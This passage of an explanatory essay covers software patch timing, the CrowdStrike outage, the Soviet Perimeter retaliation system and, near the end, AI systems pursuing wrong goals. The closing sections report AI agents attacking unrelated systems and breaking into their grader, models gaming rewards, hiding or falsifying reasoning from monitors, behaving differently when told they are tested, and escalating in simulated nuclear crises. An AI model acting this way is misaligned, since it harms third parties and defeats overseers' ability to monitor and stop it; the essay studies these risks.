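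That advice rests on only half of the model, because Beattie and colleagues couldn't draw the attack curve. Many victims never report a break-in, and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable. They also counted some fairly harmless patches as faulty, including one from Microsoft that caused no trouble for four months, until a later update conflicted with it. The figures are now 25 years old, so the method is more useful than the dates it produced.

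The crossing rule also has a mathematical weakness. It keeps the larger of the two risks as small as possible, but an owner who wants the smallest total loss should wait only while each extra day lowers the patch risk by more than it raises the attack risk. Suppose the chance of an undiscovered fault starts at 18 percent and halves every 17.5 days, roughly as in the 2002 data, and a break-in costs as much as a faulty patch. The best wait then depends on how likely a break-in is each day:

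| Chance of a break-in per day | Day when the curves cross | Day with the lowest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 49 |
| 0.3% | 23 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 18 | 9 |
| 1% | 11 | 0 |

If the daily chance of a break-in is 1 percent, an owner who follows the crossing rule accepts a total risk of about 23 percent, compared with 18 percent for installing the patch at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the daily chance of a break-in is below about 0.7 percent, because the risk of a faulty patch never falls by more than about 0.7 percentage points a day. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a faulty patch, the limit is 0.07 percent.

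### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new program code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that help Falcon recognise new methods of attack were not released in stages.

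At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released one of these files. Its patterns could refer to 21 pieces of information about what was happening on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20. One of the new patterns was the first to need the 21st, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch went undetected. The tools that built Falcon did not compare the number of inputs it supplied with the number defined for the patterns. In all 12 automated test cases, the pattern accepted anything as the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it, and the same was true of the four patterns already in use. The program that checked new files assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs. Staff trusted this program and the earlier successes, and did not test the new file in Falcon itself. Those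 successes were misleading, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the hidden maintenance mode.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Ten days later, about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

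Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Average losses per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, and insurance would probably cover no more than a fifth of the total. CIO Dive cites an estimate by the analytics firm CyberCube that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion, which might make the outage the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance.

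NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, was one of the most expensive cyberattacks. US officials put the damage at about $10 billion worldwide. The estimate of losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update covers only large American companies, so the two totals may be closer than they look. One bad update from a security company can evidently cost about as much as one of the worst attacks on record. Neither figure accounts for the attacks that updates prevent, so the comparison doesn't show that updating does more harm than good. NotPetya also complicates the choice because the hackers spread it through tampered updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, so some victims were infected by installing an update.

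CrowdStrike had little reason to hurry its 19 July update. The file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done its customers almost no harm.

### The outages of November 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of security flaws that people find. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, told the newspaper that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Even if each patch is as safe as before, installing more of them raises the chance of an outage. If each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage,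 a firm that installs 60 in a month has about a 0.6 percent chance of having one, and a firm that installs 1,200 has about an 11 percent chance.

That month several large organisations had outages within a week of each other. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe most of the explanations below:

| Outage | Cause given | Who gave it |
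|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 11–12 November | Dormant defect in an update from July | Microsoft |
| US air traffic network, 13 November | Incompatible network equipment, made worse by a cable upgrade | L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A system outage | United |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | JPMorgan |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Apple |
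| Marriott, 17 November | A technical issue | Marriott |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Patches to the programming language PHP | The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton |

The NSA's outage is the only one officially attributed to security patches. Some systems did not restart as expected after the patching, and the disruption lasted three days. The agency cited "scheduled routine maintenance", but *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a source said Clayton was right to blame the patches. It also reports that nobody had said whether AI or a person found the flaw.

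Microsoft, the US aviation authority's contractor and Apple all blamed upgrades or updates that may have been unrelated to security. Microsoft (2026) explains that its defect caused trouble only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Each of these would normally have been harmless on its own, much as in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. Microsoft has not said what the July update was for, but it says AI agents were not the cause.

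The aviation failure stopped nearly all departing US flights for about five hours and affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Its cause is still disputed. L3Harris (2026) blames two kinds of router that did not work together. Years of testing had not revealed the problem, which surfaced after engineers replaced a copper line with fibre. The transportation secretary blamed a router from a Hewlett Packard Enterprise subsidiary. That company replied that its device was not a router and had worked as configured.

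The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that patching was at times causing short-term disruption. Patching probably did cause the outage at the NSA, but the evidence that it caused the others is weak. Officials found no sign that hackers had caused any of the seven outages or that the outages were connected. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time. The public noticed the outages much more than the breach, but that is little evidence of which did more harm, since a break-in can go unnoticed for months and its victims have reasons to keep quiet.

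### Attacks that begin before the patch

In 2002 it was fairly safe to wait a few days before patching. An earlier study that Beattie and colleagues used had found that attacks on a flaw peaked long after its patch came out. But if hackers know about the flaw before its maker does, the daily risk is already high on the day of release. In the example above, raising the daily risk from 0.1 to 1 percent shortens the best wait from 49 days to none. Break-ins before the release don't affect the choice, because no patch could have prevented them. But the owner also has to search for intruders, since patching won't remove anyone already inside.

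Releasing a patch can also prompt attacks. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to learn from a patch what flaw it fixes and then exploit that flaw, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Every machine without the patch is then more exposed than it was before the release. Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks it is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them, while the former White House official Anne Neuberger calls it a more "valuable friend" to defenders.

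Hackers never exploit most flaws, though. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws published in 2026 and knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them, or about one in 73. The count leaves out attacks that nobody has detected. If Microsoft's 1,200 flaws in November were typical, hackers would exploit about 16 of them. It would make sense to patch those 16 at once and take more care over the others, but a firm has to guess which they are. If hackers are already using a flaw, a firm may be able to switch off the affected service while it tests the patch, but most firms can't do without their email for long.

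### Releasing updates in stages

Beattie and colleagues also note in a footnote that if everyone waits for others to try a patch first, nobody finds its faults. A software maker that staggers its updates avoids this problem because some customers get each update first. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection files in stages, with a pause after each, and it now lets customers choose when and where to install them.

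Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of crashing every machine that installs it, always within an hour. A machine without the update has a 1 percent chance of a break-in each day, and a break-in does as much harm as a crash. If the maker sends the update to everyone at once, an average of 1 percent of machines crash. If it sends the update to 1 percent of machines and to the rest an hour later, crashes and break-ins together affect about 0.05 percent. With a full day between the stages, the extra break-ins cancel the gain. The pause should therefore be about as long as a serious fault takes to appear, which for crashes is often very short. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to one in a hundred of the affected computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

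The outages of November 2026 show the limits of staging. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for about four months, so neither an hour's pause nor a 30-day wait would have revealed it. L3Harris had moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre largely without interruption before a problem at one remote facility in Arkansas overwhelmed the national network. Staging limits the damage only if the first machines to get the update can't bring down the rest. The owner also needs a quick way to restore the old version, which the NSA seems to have lacked for some of its systems.

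Software makers could show how long people should wait to install patches by publishing, for each one, when attacks on the flaw began, when any fault in the patch came to light and how many machines had installed it by then. These records would supply the attack curve missing from the 2002 study. If most faults appeared within hours and most attacks began days later, makers could release nearly every patch in stages within a day, with little risk from attacks or bad updates. If attacks usually began before the patch was released, owners would have to install it almost at once and accept some outages. If many faults stayed hidden for months, as Microsoft's did, waiting would achieve little, and firms would do better to spend their money on recovering quickly.

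## Automatic nuclear retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation in the 1980s, even though no one can recall a ballistic missile the way a firm can usually reverse a bad software patch. Its leaders considered automation because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response.

### A strike on the leaders

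Deterrence depends on the guarantee that a country's nuclear forces can strike back "under any circumstances," as the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) puts it. In the Soviet Union, only the top leaders could authorise a launch. An enemy who killed them and destroyed the central command post, in what strategists call a decapitating strike, might have escaped retaliation even if most Soviet missiles survived.

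Soviet leaders had particular reasons to worry in the early 1980s. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, they feared that American Pershing II missiles based in Western Europe could destroy Moscow in six minutes. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country from 1984 to 1985, was so ill that he spent most of his term in hospital.

One answer is to launch on warning, firing as soon as satellites and radars indicate an attack. Long-range missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders would have to decide within minutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls this the riskiest option, because a malfunction or a provocation could start a nuclear war. Another answer is to let military commanders retaliate if they lose contact with the leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the United States had made such arrangements from the 1950s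 until at least the mid-1980s.

A third answer is to let a machine retaliate. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine," a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought it would be a frightening deterrent but rejected it, because a failure would kill too many people too automatically.

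The threat also works only if the enemy knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but is waiting for a party congress to announce it. Some Soviet officials understood the need to tell the enemy. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary," according to a document published in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006).

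By then the Soviet Union had Perimeter, which it kept secret. When a journalist described the system to former CIA director James Woolsey years later, he said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

### How Perimeter works

Pavel Podvig, a researcher who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets that transmit launch orders. Most other writers use it for the whole system, also known as the Dead Hand. The steps below come mainly from Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited.

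1. The leaders issue a preliminary command, either in a crisis or after a warning of attack. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command connects it. It also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if the next two conditions hold.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory, using shaking of the ground, light, radiation and air pressure.
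3. Equipment at the reserve post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff, the top military command. If it can, the crew waits for their orders.
4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, the duty crew, three officers in a deep bunker, can order retaliation.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in surviving silos can then launch even if their own crews are dead.

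The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, wrote that a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them.

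Gennady Khromov, a Soviet official who worked on strategic weapons for decades, told Podvig in 2002 that the designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have checked whether they had met this goal. If the target were one launch in a million years, the 3/n rule would require three million years of operation without one to confirm it.

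### How automatic it is

Blair described Perimeter as almost fully automatic. In his account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" after the General Staff activates the system, and machines do the rest. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped build it, placed much more emphasis on the officers in the bunker. He called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to launch, since there would be little point "if half the globe is already wiped out."

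The American journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) is the source of those remarks, was less hopeful. He thought a well-drilled crew would naturally press the button after completing its short checklist.

The three mostly agree about the equipment and differ over what the people would do. Soviet planners considered a more automatic version, in which the command rockets would launch unless someone told the system to stop within a set time. They dropped it because they might not have been able to stop it, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Belyakov's 1985 complaint is further evidence that the Soviet Union had not adopted full automation by then. Podvig concludes that the command system never operated in that mode.

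A technical fault in the mid-1970s gives some support to Yarynich. It sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the error. But ignoring a strange order in peacetime is much easier than ignoring one's instructions after a nuclear explosion. Beudot adds that in exercises many officers tried to call headquarters to confirm a launch order. The Perimeter crew could not get that confirmation, because it acts only when headquarters has stopped answering.

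The officers would also know very little beyond the sensor data. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, asks whether it matters if an officer turns the key after seeing a red light or the light's signal turns it directly. It matters if officers would sometimes refuse, and nobody has good evidence of how often they would.

### The case for Perimeter

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who doubt that anyone will retaliate after their deaths have a strong reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, and Perimeter lets them wait for confirmation if they trust it to work.

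Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published Khromov's handwritten notes on the Soviet procedure, which support this argument. He wrote that the order to retaliate could come only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Until then, leaders who received a warning could issue the preliminary command, which raised the forces' readiness but launched nothing. The leaders could even have absorbed an accidental launch of a few missiles without responding.

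Soviet planners also expected to have enough weapons left to retaliate after losing most of them. According to one document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country satisfied with that level of retaliation doesn't need to launch its missiles before they are hit, but it does need a way to order the launch afterward.

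How much credit Perimeter deserves depends on what the Soviet Union would have done without it. Beudot writes that the earlier policy was to launch on warning, in which case the system removed a serious danger. Khromov held that the Soviet Union had never relied on launch on warning and had chosen to ride out an attack in the early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter went on duty. Podvig agrees, and his account is probably the better one because he knew Khromov and worked from Soviet documents. If he is right, Perimeter made an existing policy more credible but did not end a practice of launching on warning.

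Relieving pressure this way also carries a risk. The preliminary command is easier to give than a launch order because it is reversible, but it arms the backup. A false warning that would never have led leaders to launch might lead them to activate the system, removing one of its three safeguards.

### Comparing the two chances

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, protects against a decapitating strike but risks being triggered falsely during a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, counts a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. The other two are a false alarm from an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional war.

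A false trigger may look extremely unlikely because the safeguards must fail together. Suppose leaders have activated the system in a crisis, the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack, and the post has a 1 in 100 chance of losing contact with the leaders for a reason other than an attack. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 in 100,000 such crises.

But both safeguards may fail from the same cause. A single missile fired by accident, or a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow, would set off the sensors and could also kill the leaders. The leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion, as Khromov thought possible, but they could not make that choice if they were dead. If such an event happens in 1 crisis in 1,000, both safeguards are a hundred times more likely to fail together.

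The table uses that figure and several other invented ones. Without a backup, an enemy attempts a decapitating strike in 10 of every 10,000 crises, and leaders launch on a false warning in 5. A backup that the enemy knows about cuts the attempts to 2. Any backup, even a secret one, cuts mistaken launches to 1, because the leaders know about it. The duty crew refuses to act on a false trigger half the time.

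| Wars per 10,000 crises | Decapitating strike | Launch on false warning | False trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 10 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Known backup with a crew | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Known backup, fully automatic | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Secret backup with a crew | 10 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Secret backup, fully automatic | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 |

With these figures, a backup that the enemy knows about nearly halves the number of wars, while a secret one is slightly worse than having none. The Soviet Union kept its backup secret, and according to Podvig it did not try to explain even the general principles of its command system to the United States. Americans might not have believed an explanation, since they did not believe the Soviet promise in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first.

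The crew prevents five false triggers per 10,000 crises. But it might also refuse to launch after a real attack, and an enemy who expected this would be less afraid to strike. A fully automatic system would be better only if the crew's presence led the enemy to launch more than five additional strikes per 10,000 crises.

Counting wars also treats them all as equally bad. Without a backup, a successful decapitating strike destroys one country, whereas retaliation destroys two. If a war that destroys both countries counts as twice as bad, the harm score is 20 with no backup, 16 with the known crewed backup and 26 with the known automatic one. By this measure, full automation does more harm than having no backup, though it still prevents some wars.

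Changing the invented numbers can reverse any of these results. If a false trigger happens in 1 crisis in 100,000, as it would if the safeguards failed independently, every backup in the table leads to fewer wars than having no backup. Nobody can test which of the two estimates is right, because the world has had few nuclear crises and no decapitating strikes.

### False alarms

The best evidence on how such systems fail comes from early-warning systems, which have reported many attacks that were not happening. Beudot puts the number of errors in the American system at more than 100 in 18 months. By the 3/n rule, 100 errors without a launch show only that the chance of a launch per error was below about 3 percent. This limit probably overstates the danger, because people dismissed most errors easily, though some were harder to dismiss.

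On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens showed missiles on their way from Soviet submarines, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided the alarm was false. It happened again three days later, and engineers traced both alarms to a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. The chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos in routine messages that should have reported no missiles.

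The Soviet Union had made almost the same mistake with training data on 13 January 1978. A commander at a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran it in training mode without telling headquarters. The data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

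The best-known false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very tense, and the KGB had told its agents to treat Western plans for a first strike as their "main objective," according to the National Security Archive (2018). A new satellite system, in service for only nine months, reported one American missile launch and then several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the computers, and they found nothing wrong. But the launches did not appear on the visual display, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

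Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the warning system was too new to trust. An automatic system could have made these judgements only if its designers had thought of them beforehand. A later inquiry reportedly found that the warning system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

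Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this is exaggerated, since officers higher up would probably have recognised the error too, and could at most have obtained the preliminary command from the leaders. He is similarly sceptical about January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had given notice of the launch, but apparently nobody had passed it on. President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase that day, but the evidence suggests that officials showed him how it worked the day after.

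These false alarms alone could not have caused Perimeter to launch, because it also required signs of nuclear explosions, and there were none. They are evidence about how easily leaders might be led to activate it, but they are a much stronger argument against any system that would retaliate before the missiles land, because it would have only the kind of data that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

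The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a few cases in which individual Russian missile silos or regiments wrongly reported that they were in "combat mode." The main system could still have prevented an accidental launch.

### A proposal for an American version

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between a warning and the first explosion, and that a president might be left with too little time to decide. They suggested an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose among responses that people had settled in advance, and direct the nuclear forces.

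Their concern resembles the one that led to Perimeter, but their remedy is riskier. Perimeter lets leaders wait, and it requires nuclear explosions before anyone can launch. A system that makes up for lost minutes would presumably have to act on the warning alone, and a fault like the one in 1980 could then start a war.

Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that the idea should not be revived. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said that he strongly favoured AI across the department but would hesitate to use it in nuclear command and control. Such a system would probably be hard to train well, because no records exist of a real nuclear attack on a country with modern warning sensors. AI models have also sometimes escalated in simulated nuclear crises.

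The United States also needs a dead hand less than the Soviet Union did. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where an enemy cannot easily find them, so a president who waits does not lose the ability to retaliate. The president could still run out of time to give the order. Backup command posts, a clear line of succession and protected communications reduce that danger without giving a machine authority to launch. Delegating authority to commanders also reduces it, but one of them might launch by mistake.

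### Russian and American policy in 2026

In September 2026 journalists reported that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on a collection of more than two million procurement documents. From 2018 to 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the bunker, and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

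Podvig disputes the word "reactivated" because Russia never switched the system off. The purchases are good evidence of a large upgrade but show little about who, or what, would order a launch. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quotes better evidence on that question. A Russian colonel wrote that the bunker went on combat duty in 2023, and the retired general Viktor Khalin wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike." Podvig answers that this capability also existed in the 1980s. There is no public evidence that Russia has put the system in automatic mode.

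Russia's published doctrine has changed in ways that weaken the case for Perimeter. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data about a missile launch against Russia as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep enemies guessing, and that Russia still lacks the warning time for such a policy. But if Russian leaders do intend to launch on warning, Perimeter has not removed the pressure to launch early, contrary to what its defenders say. Podvig worries more about the automated assessment of warnings in both countries than about the key in the bunker, because people who accept a computer's assessment without question add no protection.

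American policy leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes a network of perhaps more than 200 systems that supports the president's "exclusive authority" to use them. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to that decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar principle into that year's defence act. The Senate committee's draft ban on AI in launch decisions would go further.

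Russia and the United States could learn something about the chance of a false trigger by recording how often their explosion sensors gave false reports, how often command posts lost contact with the leadership, and above all how often one event caused both. Exercises that crews believed to be real would show how many officers refuse an order that looks wrong, but would themselves be dangerous. If the two faults never coincided over decades of records and many crews questioned a doubtful order, a backup with a crew would look much safer than a policy of launching on warning. If one event commonly caused both faults, or nearly every crew obeyed, it would be hard to justify activating the system in a crisis. Neither the records nor the exercises would show how often an enemy had considered a decapitating strike and decided against it. Historians may find some evidence in archives, but states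 are unlikely to open them while the weapons are still on alert.

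## Automated systems that pursue the wrong objective

An automated system can do harm by working well towards a goal its owner did not want. AI researchers call such a goal a misaligned objective. Most malfunctions, by contrast, can do no more harm once engineers find them, as with the faulty chip that put false missiles on American warning screens in 1980.

A wrong goal can make a failure last longer. Knight Capital's runaway trading program did nothing to stay connected to the market, so staff could have ended the losses at any moment by unplugging it. But almost any goal is easier to reach while a system is running, so a capable system with the wrong goal may work around attempts to stop it. A program that takes ten harmful actions a minute will take 100 if staff shut it down after ten minutes. If it copies itself to a computer outside the company and staff need a week to find the copy,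 it will take about 100,000.

Ordinary machines usually become safer as they become more capable. A gun that recognises aircraft better, for example, shoots down fewer friendly ones. But a more capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm with each action, act faster and evade its owner for longer. The database agent that passed its tests without storing any data was a mild case, because anyone who noticed could reject its work.

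### Attacks that nobody ordered

A more serious case happened in 2026 and is named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

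Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If developers make agents more capable faster than they correct the agents' goals, the same kind of incident does more damage each time.

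Models can acquire wrong goals through reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error and earn rewards for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at earning the reward without doing the work, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some bypass safety restrictions if this earns a higher score.

Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Mills, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a supervisor could watch every step and still not know when to intervene.

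Software caps are less dependable against a system that pursues the wrong objective, because an agent that can break into the program grading its work may also be able to break into the one limiting it. Running the agent on a computer with no network connection is a better cap, but it rules out much of what people want agents to do.

### AI models in simulated wars

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models play a leader who could start a war to make another government change its policy. The scenarios varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and the models rated their willingness to fight from 0 to 100.

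The average was 21, but it fell to 7 when the instructions began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values," and every model's average went down. Without the sentence, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other fact. With it, civilian victims had the most influence on 12 models, mostly because the chance of success mattered less, as civilians did not clearly matter more than before. Chupilkin doesn't take this as proof of deception, but it means that a buyer who asks a model about its values may learn little about how it will weigh a decision when nobody mentions values. This is a further difficulty with models that recognise tests.

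*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. The model that most often advises restraint can also be the one most likely to recommend nuclear use. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

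The answers also varied between attempts. A model gave the same answer on all five attempts for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts but not others. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

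The language and framing of a question can also change how a model responds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource, and the one with nuclear weapons can win by launching them. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

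*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

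| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in another, and each time an accident escalated its choice to all-out war. Both choices were already close enough to all-out war for an accident to cause it.

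In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it restrained. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, and nuclear threats or strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time.

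The results fit with earlier work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) also used invented countries. Jensen and colleagues report that most models in that study escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and that a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. They also cite a simulated war between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

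These experiments don't show what a model would do in a real crisis. The models received only a few paragraphs about invented or simplified situations, no one could die, and no officials questioned the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private talks with the other side. Developers have since replaced most of the models with much stronger ones. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence such a decision through the analysis it gives officials.

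Games also make it hard to tell whether a model has the wrong goal. Payne's rules let a side win with a nuclear strike on the last turn, so a model that launched one may have been doing what the game rewarded. The score left out most of what makes nuclear war terrible. But owners of real systems can also leave important things out of a score, and the experiments show that models don't reliably take those things into account on their own.

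### Why developers might deploy anyway

A developer that suspects its system has the wrong goal would seem to have every reason to wait. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of why it might not. It makes four main assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters.
- Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
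- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and 1 minus their "enmity" to the others. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

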